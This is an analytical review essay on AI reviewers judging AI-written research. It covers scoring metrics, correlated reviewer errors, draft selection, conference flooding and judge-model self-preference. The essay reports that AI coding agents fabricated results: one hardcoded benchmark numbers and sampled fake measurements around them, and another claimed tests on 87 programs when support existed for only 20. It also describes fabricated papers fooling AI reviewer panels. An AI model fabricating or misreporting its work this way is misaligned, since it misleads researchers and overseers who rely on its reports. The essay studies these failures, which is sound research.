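# AI Review of AI-Written Research: Whether It Filters Quality or Lets Errors Through Unseen

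## Peer review by machine and how to tell whether it works

In peer review, researchers read and judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are systems trained on text, are now used both to write papers and to review them. Some LLM-based systems carry out experiments and write whole research papers. Others, called AI reviewers, read a paper and return comments, a score or a verdict. When one model writes a paper and another scores it, quite possibly nobody else reads it closely. Either the score still separates good work from bad, or errors get through both models unnoticed.

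Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote "The Algebra of Compiler Passes", a paper about how the optimisation steps inside a compiler affect one another. It was part of an experiment that Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), in which three coding agents received 13 computer science topics and, with very little guidance, chose ideas, ran experiments and wrote 117 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online AI reviewer that sees only the manuscript, scored the paper 5.60 out of 10. The same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of human papers that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted in 2025. But Claude Code had reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, and the researchers found support for only 20 in the files behind the paper.

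That kind of reading is slow, and papers are now easy to produce. For *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers to review the 166 papers their automated system had written. After three weeks, 26 still had no completed review.

### What peer review is for

*AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes several purposes of peer review: checking that methods are sound and conclusions follow, judging originality and significance, catching errors and misconduct, and engaging constructively with authors. In practice a reviewer selects papers, finds errors and improves drafts, and can do one of these jobs well while failing at another. For example, an AI reviewer might improve a paper with invented results by sending back six useful suggestions, then recommend accepting it.

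In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou says AI review is best at catching checkable inconsistencies, such as a number in a table that differs from the number in the text. He considers it weaker at assessing novelty and significance, where its judgments can border on sycophancy. The reviewer could not have checked the mismatch involving the 87 benchmarks, because it was between the text and files that the reviewer never saw.

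### How an AI reviewer works

A program sends the text of the paper to a model, along with instructions and a rubric that lists what to assess and what each score means. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a typical reviewer of this kind to grade the papers written by their system, The AI Scientist. The reviewer's instructions follow the guidelines that NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, gives to human reviewers. The model returns lists of strengths and weaknesses, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score, a confidence rating, and a decision to accept or reject. The system collects five such reviews. The model then acts as an area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews at a conference, and makes a final decision based on all five.

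When a system decides from scores alone, someone has to choose the acceptance threshold. *The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier account of the same project, set it at 6, a "weak accept" on the NeurIPS scale. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers by AI authors, had three models score each submission from 1 to 6. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), papers averaging 4.0 or more went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers had first refined the models' instructions over several rounds so that their scores on old ICLR papers would track the human scores as closely as possible.

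Elaborate instructions may matter less than expected. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared a full reviewing pipeline, with a rubric of about 2,200 words and a second pass to check citations, with a one-paragraph prompt asking the same model how good the paper was. On 100 ICLR 2026 submissions, the pipeline was slightly better at distinguishing accepted from rejected papers, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The pipeline more clearly improved consistency. Its score for a given paper varied by 0.7 points out of 100 between runs, compared with 2.8 for the one-paragraph prompt.

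The rubric does decide which faults can sink a paper. Georgantas's system computes its overall score from five sub-scores:

overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citation) / 11.5

Rigour counts for about 17% of the overall score, so a paper that loses 30 points on rigour drops about 5 points overall. An extra 15 points for novelty offsets that loss.

### Agreeing on average and filtering nothing

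Suppose four of ten submitted papers are sound and six have a serious flaw. A human panel and two AI reviewers score them from 1 to 10, and a paper needs at least a 6 to be accepted. All the numbers are invented.

| Paper | Actual quality | Human panel | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | sound | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | sound | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | sound | 5 | 5 | 8 |
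| 5 | flawed | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | flawed | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | flawed | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | flawed | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | flawed | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | flawed | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average score | | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Sound papers accepted | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Flawed papers accepted | | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Discrimination is how well scores separate good work from bad, regardless of how high the scores are. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn good paper outscores a randomly drawn bad one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the human panel gets 0.92, Reviewer A 0.5 and Reviewer B 1. The false acceptance rate, the share of bad papers that a reviewer accepts, is 17% for the panel, 50% for A and 100% for B.

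Reviewer B is the most useful of the three, although it looks like the worst. It is lenient, meaning that it scores papers higher than human reviewers do, but raising the threshold to 8 removes every mistake. Reviewer A shows rating compression, meaning that it gives nearly the same score to papers of different quality. The small differences that remain are unrelated to quality, so no threshold can fix the problem. Anyone who checked Reviewer A by comparing averages would still approve of it, because its average matches the human average exactly.

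The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gives papers about the same average score as human reviewers do, but its scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones much less. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted. Human reviewers had given the accepted papers 6.54 on average and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The AI reviewer's averages were 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. Weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, the overall averages were 5.5 for the humans and 5.4 for the AI reviewer. The researchers also labelled the recommendations in the AI's reviews by hand. By those labels, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected.

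The reviewer's own web page, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, reports a more favorable result, a correlation of 0.42 between the AI's scores and one human reviewer's, against 0.41 between two humans. This is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a reviewer whose scores fall in a narrow range can still do well on it. Even so, accepting half of the rejected papers is hard to reconcile with human-level filtering.

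An AI reviewer that gives most papers similar scores can still be useful if it ranks them correctly. In the larger part of Georgantas's test, on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, about half of all scores fell between 64 and 71 out of 100. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of those in the highest, and the AUROC was 0.82. The developer was testing its own product, but Georgantas fixed the hypotheses before matching scores to outcomes. The result is evidence that the reviewer can tell stronger submissions from weaker ones, though at a conference where most authors are people rather than AI systems.

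The leniency of AI reviewers varies widely with the model. In *GUIDE* (2025), the same AI review agent accepted 17.1%, 69.2% or 85.4% of a set of ICLR papers depending on which of three models ran it. The actual acceptance rate was 31.7%. Newer models also differ in the scores they give. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon gave five AI-written papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse Wonder gave the same papers an average of 4.1.

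Summary figures can hide which kinds of errors a reviewer makes. Yamada and colleagues report that on 2025 ICLR papers their AI reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66, the same as human reviewers in an experiment at NeurIPS. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.) But the humans accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52% of those they should have accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted 52% and rejected 17%. The AI reviewer's errors might be a reasonable trade if good papers are common. If only 10 of 100 papers are good, however, the humans would accept about 15 bad papers and 5 good ones at those rates, and the AI reviewer about 47 bad and 8 good. The AI reviewer's kind of error therefore does the most harm when many submissions are weak machine-written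 papers.

### What to check a reviewer against

All of these figures depend on a ground truth, an independent standard of quality to check the review against. Several such standards exist, but each has a flaw.

Human scores are the cheapest, since ICLR publishes its reviews, but they contain a lot of personal opinion. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed around 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014 and split each one into three parts:

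score = f + b + e

Here f is the quality that all the paper's reviewers see, b is how generous or severe the reviewer is in general, and e is the part of the reviewer's opinion of this paper that the others do not share. The variance of f was 1.28 and that of e was 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores is individual opinion.

Human acceptance decisions at a top conference pool several reviewers and a discussion, and they are clearly better than chance but still far from a gold standard. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme that year, put 166 papers through two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process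 Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers and got 50.6%. The 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of all papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random.

Review decisions are noisier for the top papers. If NeurIPS 2021 had accepted only the papers that one committee wanted for talks, the other committee would have rejected 89% of them. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and citations seven years later among papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. This helps a little, because a filter has to catch poor papers. But decisions don't show which faults a committee missed, and an AI reviewer that matched committees perfectly would miss the same faults.

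Almost all of these scores and decisions are also for papers written by people, and AI-written papers may fail in different ways. In *MLReplicate* (2026), three AI reviewers and a group of human experts assessed papers written by automated research systems, and the humans were markedly more critical.

Some researchers check an AI reviewer against a second one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had Gemini and Claude score 75 AI-written papers and took the 0.907 correlation between their scores as validation of automated evaluation. But agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and both be wrong.

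Tests with planted errors don't depend on opinion, because the researcher who inserts an error knows what the reviewer should find. But people plant the errors they can think of, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted. Human reviewers have done poorly on such tests. In a 1998 study that Porsdam Mann and colleagues recount, journal reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

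Another approach is to ask experts to rate each criticism separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, argue that matching verdicts do not show whether reviews agree on substance, since two reviews can reach the same recommendation through entirely different criticisms. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals, for correctness, significance and evidence. The ratings are not fully consistent, as two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance 60% of the time. The method also cannot detect faults that every reviewer missed, because experts rate only the criticisms that reviewers made. And because journals published all 82 papers, the ratings cannot show whether an AI reviewer would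 have stopped a bad one.

Outside checks are tests whose result does not depend on a model's opinion of the text, such as a proof checker or a rerun experiment. They are the standard least open to persuasion, but also the narrowest. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that it is useful. A careless check can also miss errors. One paper that Zhang and colleagues inspected, written by Moonshot AI's agent Kimi Code, was about adapting vision models at test time. Its code contained the benchmark results as fixed numbers and produced the "measurements" by sampling around them. Rerunning that code would have given much the same results as the paper, so someone had to read the code to find the problem.

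### Deception without intent

AI review can fail through what might be called mutual deception, in which a paper misleads its reviewer and the reviewer's verdict then misleads everyone else. The cause can be fabrication, as with Kimi Code's invented measurements, whatever one believes about a model's intentions. A blind spot shared by author and reviewer does the same damage. Claude Code wrote a paper on data-cleaning pipelines that overlaps substantially with an earlier study, ShapleyPipe, but does not cite it or compare against it. An AI reviewer that searched the literature in the same way and missed the same study would score the paper as new work, even though neither had lied. How often author and reviewer make the same mistakes therefore matters more than whether either of them can lie.

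AI review can be tested on AI-written papers that have already been checked independently for faults. If it filters quality, sound papers should score clearly higher than faulty ones, and some threshold should stop most of the faulty papers while passing most of the sound ones. This should hold even when the same model writes and reviews the papers. It should also hold when authors revise to please the reviewer, so papers that gain higher scores should also do better on outside checks.

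If errors pass unseen, AI reviewers will accept faulty papers almost as often as sound ones, and the errors they miss will be concentrated among the kinds that models make as authors. Review scores will rise as papers are revised, but rerunning the experiments and checking the proofs will show no improvement. The answer could also differ by type of fault. If a reviewer catches nearly every mismatched number but almost no invented experiments, its value as a filter will depend on which fault is more common in AI-written papers.

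## What theory says about machines judging machine work

Some failures of AI review and some of the conditions under which it can work follow from simple algebra. The numbers in the worked examples are hypothetical unless they come from a named work.

### Adding more reviewers

The obvious remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to ask several and average their scores. Yamada and colleagues do this by collecting five reviews from one model. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of M reviewers scores papers with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error in their average score then has this variance:

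variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / M]

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), the number of independent reviewers who would do equally well.

| Reviewers on the panel | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
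| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, three reviewers are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2.

Human reviewers may have the same problem. In the formal model behind *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning peer review, one full review correlates about 0.54 with a paper's quality. The proposal's data cannot show whether the noise in reviews is independent between reviewers or shared. If it is independent, the average of three reviews would correlate 0.74 with quality. If it correlates at 0.5 between reviewers, three reviews would reach 0.62, and adding more would raise the figure to at most 0.67. If the noise is entirely shared, the correlation stays at 0.54 regardless of the number of reviewers.

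Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove a bias they all share, and adding reviewers can make a wrong decision more certain. If the bias is the same for every paper, a higher acceptance threshold corrects it. The harmful kind favours particular flawed papers, such as ones whose invented results look cleaner than real results. Suppose such a paper deserves a 5 and needs a 6 to be accepted, and reviewers overrate it by 1.5 points on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1.5. One reviewer would accept it 63% of the time, a panel of three 72%, a panel of ten 85%, and a panel of a hundred almost always.

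This is the right way to read a guarantee that Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, give for panels of AI reviewers. For M equally weighted reviewers they prove that

chance of a wrong decision ≤ exp[ −Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔Rγ) ]

where γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the acceptance threshold, and R is the width of the scoring scale. The chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the panel grows, which sounds reassuring. But a "wrong" decision in the proof is one that differs from what the panel would decide if all its random variation averaged out. The proof never compares that decision with the truth.

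The proof also assumes that the reviewers' noise is independent. This is plausible because the proof counts as noise only each model's variation around its own average score for the paper, and separate runs do vary independently. But any mistake the models share goes into the panel's average, which the proof treats as the right answer. For the flawed paper above, scored from 1 to 10, the bound is exp(−M/30), where M is the number of reviewers. With three reviewers the bound is 90%, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. With a hundred it is 4%, so the proof almost guarantees that the panel will accept the flawed paper.

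Jiang and colleagues checked the bound on 5,000 simulated papers, using simulated reviewers designed to be independent. Going from one reviewer to three cut the noise variance by about two-thirds. If the reviewers had been correlated at ρ = 0.5, the cut would have been only one-third. Their real panel consisted of three OpenAI models, and it accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the strategy used to make the papers impressive. They say that integrity checking failed even though the mathematics of aggregation was sound.

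Shared errors can become the majority answer in a whole literature as well as on a panel. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, considers a yes-or-no question on which many papers report an answer and readers follow the majority. Each careful paper has the same independent probability of being right, while the AI-written papers all repeat one model's answer. If 30 of 100 papers are AI-written, careful papers are right 80% of the time, and the model is wrong, then 56 papers give the right answer and 44 the wrong one, so the majority is still right.

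If an AI reviewer makes the same error, accepting every paper with the wrong answer and half of those with the right one, all 44 wrong papers get through but only 28 of the right ones do. In Kuhle's formula, the share of AI-written papers needed to make the majority wrong drops from 37.5% to 16.7%. If the reviewer accepted fewer than a quarter of the right papers, most accepted papers would be wrong even if none were AI-written.

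This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI-written papers copy the model's answer every time. If they did so only half the time, the 37.5% would double to 75%. The second is that the AI reviewer is no more likely to accept correct dissent than incorrect dissent. The second assumption is harsh, since a reviewer that can follow an argument at all should do better, but it does identify the danger of a reviewer rejecting papers because they disagree with its own answer.

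### When polish costs almost nothing

Reviewers short of time have long used good writing as a rough sign of good research. The economist Michael Spence's signalling model explains when such a shortcut works. A signal separates good senders from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send, and hard enough that they don't bother.

Suppose an author would spend up to 10 units of effort to get a paper accepted. Writing a polished paper takes 4 units if the results are sound and 12 if they are unsound, because the author then has to reconcile numbers that don't fit. Only authors with sound results will polish, and a reviewer who accepts only polished papers will be right every time. Then a language model cuts the effort to 0.5 units for sound results and 1 for unsound ones. Polishing unsound work still takes twice the effort, but both amounts are far below 10, so everyone polishes,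 which economists call a pooling equilibrium. If 30% of submissions are sound, a polished paper is 30% likely to be sound, and the reviewer learns nothing from the writing.

There is some evidence that complex writing is already becoming a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more complex writing goes with a higher chance of publication among papers written without LLMs, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. If LLMs only made strong and weak papers read alike, the relation would disappear rather than reverse, so researchers with weaker papers may be relying on the models more heavily.

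The best estimate of the harm from losing such a signal comes from a different market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates a signalling model with data from Freelancer.com, where workers submit written job applications, and then simulates the market with uninformative applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated and concern job applications, whereas journals have referees who read more than the cover letter.

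Reviews are also signals, because an editor reads a detailed report as evidence that the reviewer studied the paper. A model can now write such a report for a reviewer who did not. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) treats this as a game between authors, reviewers and an editor, in which shirking is attractive to reviewers only above a critical level of AI capability, because below it the editor does not find machine-written reports plausible enough.

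When the text gives no useful signal, readers rely on what they already knew, often the author's name. Kuhle models readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it. In one of his examples, a reader gains 1 from a correct result and loses 2 from an incorrect one. If checking a paper takes attention worth 0.3, readers do best to check authors who are right between 30% and 85% of the time, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. When writing takes less effort, more papers appear, and attention becomes scarcer and more valuable. If a check takes attention worth 0.6, readers do best to check only authors who are right between 60% and 70% of the time, and at two thirds they do best to check no one. The process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing.

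Review can therefore still work where checking is easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. In the same way, an AI reviewer can catch errors without being a better researcher than the AI author, as long as the author must provide something that is easy to check and hard to fake.

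Many claims in empirical papers are harder to check than to make. An author can write "we tested 87 programs" with no effort, but a reviewer must open the files or rerun the tests to confirm it.

The value of a check depends on how much it settles as well as how much effort it takes. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) divide the effort a check takes by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten hours on a proof that settles the matter count as 10. Two hours on a simulation with a decisiveness of 0.1 count as 20, so the simulation is the less efficient check even though it takes less time. They argue for AI tools that verify claims over tools that predict scores. Two of the three are affiliated with CSPaper, an AI review company.

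In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes to stop treating prose as evidence. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and a machine-verifiable appendix of any length. Models would check the experimental record, and people would judge whether the work was worth doing.

### Choosing the best-scored draft

So far authors have written one paper each. With cheap writing they can produce many drafts, run an AI reviewer on all of them and submit the winner. Let the reviewer's score be

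s = q + b·p + e

where q is the paper's quality, p is its polish, b is the number of points the reviewer gives for each unit of polish, and e is noise. Polish here stands for anything that raises the score without making the research better.

The first case is ten rewrites of the same study, which all have the same quality, so their scores differ only through polish and noise. If polish and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring draft will be about 2.2 points above a typical one, half from polish and half from noise. A study worth a 5 therefore scores about 7.2. The noise doesn't carry over to the conference's own review, but if the conference's reviewer has the same taste, the polish still counts, and the paper gets about 6.1 on average. With a threshold of 6, the study goes from a likely rejection to a slightly better than even chance of acceptance without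 any change to the research.

If the ten drafts report different studies, choosing by score does improve quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If quality has a variance of 1, the polish term 2 and noise 1, all independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten drafts is expected to score 3.1 points above average, with 0.8 points coming from quality and 1.5 from polish. For the highest-scoring of a hundred, the figures are 5.0, 1.3 and 2.5. Quality accounts for a quarter of the gain however many drafts there are, because its share is the square of the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.5 here. You et al. derive the same rule for highly cited papers and call it a winner's curse.

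Selection can also make papers worse when whatever raises the score damages the research, as leaving out an unfavourable test does. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the polish term 2 and noise 1, with a correlation of −0.6 between quality and polish. On average, the best-scored of ten drafts will score 2.9 points above the mean, but its quality will be 0.16 points below that of a draft picked at random. In general, selection lowers quality when the covariance between quality and the polish term is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality.

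Normal distributions may also understate the gains a persistent author can find. If most tweaks gain little but a few gain a great deal, the best result keeps improving with more attempts. You et al. show this for a Pareto distribution, a standard model for rare large values. With a tail exponent of 3, making ten times as many attempts roughly doubles the typical best gain.

### Fixed acceptance rates

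Volume can also change outcomes for papers nobody rewrote. Many conferences accept a steady share of what they receive. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, found that NeurIPS accepted 25.5% of papers on average from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. ICML and AAAI, two other large conferences, varied more, by about 3 points. Shan and colleagues argue that someone could exploit a fixed rate by flooding a conference with papers meant to be rejected. If the conference accepts a share α of all submissions and rejects nearly all the fakes, then

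acceptance rate for human papers = α × (1 + fakes / human papers)

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 human-written papers and 5,000 fakes, and accepts 25% of all submissions. It accepts 3,750 papers, nearly all of them human-written, so the acceptance rate for human-written papers rises to 37.5%. The extra places go to papers the conference would otherwise have rejected.

The attack is cheap in total but can be expensive per extra acceptance. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper and put automated submission at under a dollar, so 5,000 fake papers would cost about $17,000. But the higher acceptance rate helps every human author equally, so an attacker with ten papers of their own gains only 1.25 extra acceptances on average, at about $13,000 each. For a group with a hundred papers, each extra acceptance costs about $1,300.

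The formula also holds only if reviewers can recognise the fakes. If an AI reviewer could not tell them from human papers at all, the fakes would take 1,250 of the 3,750 places and the human acceptance rate would stay at 25%. The attacker would gain nothing, but a third of the programme would be fake. The organisers could prevent the original attack by accepting papers that meet a fixed standard instead of accepting a fixed share, but this helps only if the reviewer can apply the standard.

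Too many submissions can degrade review even if nobody intends an attack. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, model a venue with a fixed acceptance rate and find that doubling the review noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. They suggest that a lottery which rejects some weaker papers before review could more than offset this loss. This result depends on their assumption that noise falls with the eighth power of the load, so that 10% fewer papers would cut the noise by more than half. Few real conferences are likely to be that sensitive to load.

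### When verdicts feed back

In a closed loop, AI verdicts shape later AI authors or reviewers and nothing outside corrects them. For example, a developer might train the next AI reviewer on papers that the last one accepted. If the last one favoured polish, the training set will contain too much of it, and the next reviewer may favour it more. A simple equation shows when this gets out of hand. Let b(t) be the reviewer's excess reward for polish in round t:

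b(t+1) = (1 − a) × g × b(t) + d

Here g is how much each round amplifies the existing bias, d is the fresh bias added each round, and a is the share of verdicts that an outside check corrects. The bias levels off if (1 − a) × g is below 1, so a must exceed 1 − 1/g, or about 17% when g = 1.2. The table starts with no bias and uses d = 0.1.

| Share of verdicts corrected | (1 − a) × g | Bias after 10 rounds | Bias after 20 rounds | In the long run |
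|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 2.6 | 18.7 | grows without limit |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.4 | 4.6 | grows without limit |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.61 | settles at 0.63, or 6.25 × d |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | settles at 0.25, or 2.5 × d |

Checking 10% of verdicts slows the growth of the bias but doesn't stop it. If 30% are checked, the bias levels off, but at more than six times the amount that enters in one round.

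The equation is an illustration, not a measured law. The value of 1.2 is a guess, and if g is below 1, the loop is stable without outside checks. A real scoring scale has a maximum, so the bias would eventually stop growing. The equation also assumes that verdicts are chosen for checking at random and that each check removes all the bias from the verdict.

The closest published counterpart gives a much higher threshold. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues set up a game in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful reading and shortcuts. Both groups drift towards whatever pays better. In the illustrative case, acceptance is worth 1 and authors expect these payoffs:

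| Type of work | Under careful review | Under shortcut review |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to get accepted | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

In each cell, the first number is the chance of acceptance and the second is the effort the work takes. Authors do better with exploratory work as long as reviewers take shortcuts in less than a quarter of reviews. Reviewers do better with careful reading as long as fewer than half of authors aim mainly at acceptance, because work aimed at acceptance adds to reviewers' load. The community therefore has two stable states, one with exploration and careful review and one with neither, and which it reaches depends on where it starts. In the second state, authors still get 65% of papers accepted, but the accepted work is worth 40% less.

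A venue using audits alone would have to give more than 75% of submissions a careful outside review to pull a community out of the bad state. At that level, shortcuts decide fewer than a quarter of cases, even if every ordinary reviewer uses them. The 17% in the simple loop is lower because those checks only have to keep a bias from growing, whereas Liu and colleagues' audits have to change authors' behaviour after bad habits have spread. A temporary programme can be enough if it lasts until careful review can sustain itself. In one run this took 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to months or years.

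Liu and colleagues chose these parameters themselves, and whether the second state is worse than the first depends on one of them. They value acceptance-oriented work, once accepted, at 0.6 and exploratory work at 1. Raising the 0.6 to 1.2 changes no one's behaviour but makes the second state, where everyone takes shortcuts, the more valuable one. In another of their variations, which fits AI authors better, authors can produce twice as many acceptance-oriented papers in the same period. Their payoff under careful review becomes 0.70 against 0.45, so careful review no longer deters them. The good state then stops being stable, even though reviewers are no worse than before.

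You and colleagues reach a similar result by following effort. In their formal model a share v of papers gets a decisive check, and reviewers judge the rest by signs that carry extra noise. The correlation between scores and true value is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − v)² × r)

where r is the variance of that noise divided by the variance of true value. With r = 5 and every paper checked, the correlation is 1. If submissions double and checking capacity does not, v falls to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.67. At ten times the submissions it is 0.44. Authors respond to this. Suppose the first unit of real research effort adds 1 point to a paper's score, and the same effort spent on appearances adds 1.5 points when nobody checks. Once fewer than a third of papers get a check, the best strategy is to spend nothing on real research.

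They overstate the case in calling this collapse a mathematical inevitability. It follows if claims and imitations keep getting easier to produce while the capacity to check them stays the same, but they propose using AI to expand that capacity. Still, their condition for collapse does not depend on a venue's reputation, so a conference whose past decisions were good may already be giving authors bad incentives.

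Feedback of this kind can arise with human reviewers alone. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a loop in which more submissions make review less accurate, and less accurate review tempts more authors to submit to venues above their level. AI authors would make submissions grow faster. AI reviewers could relieve the overload, but only if their verdicts are accurate enough to deter authors from submitting weak papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a related process in which authors adapt to whatever regularities they find in AI evaluation.

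All the calculations about audits assume that the auditor does not share the reviewers' problems. Liu and colleagues specify that the audits use outside resources, because taking the time from the same volunteers would leave them less for their ordinary reviews. Independent judgment matters just as much as separate resources. Suppose a conference in the simple loop audits 30% of verdicts with a second model that has half the first one's bias. Each audit then removes only half of the bias, so the multiplier is 1.02 instead of the 0.84 it would be with an unbiased auditor. The bias still grows, even though the conference audits almost twice as many verdicts as the threshold requires.

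## Experiments on models that grade other models' answers

A judge model grades another model's output, on any task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

The newest models are very accurate judges on some tasks and mediocre on others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which a reference label marks one as better, so guessing would get half right. On average, the three models matched the label on 92% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judge models, but on only 71% of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer models. Five small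 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 66% and 65% respectively, so the much stronger models did only six points better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the 29% of cases where the stronger models differed from that dataset's labels may reflect disagreement about values rather than error, since people also differ over the best answer to a risky request.

Judges also do best when the choice is easy. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two answers came from models of similar strength, and nearly always when one model was much stronger. Papers near a conference's acceptance threshold are more like the answers from models of similar strength.

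### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output, or that of similar models, higher than the quality warrants. If this tendency is strong, a model should not review papers it wrote.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections that included human-written summaries. Each model saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and was asked in separate questions which summary was better and which one it had written. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because the order alone often decided the answer. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%.

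GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. After training on 500 articles to recognise their own text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy. The more reliably a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. In one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false.

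The experiment has no independent measure of which summary was better. If a model's own summaries are better than the alternatives, it should prefer them, and that preference would not be a bias.

Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, but largely because those answers are right. Harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had trouble answering.

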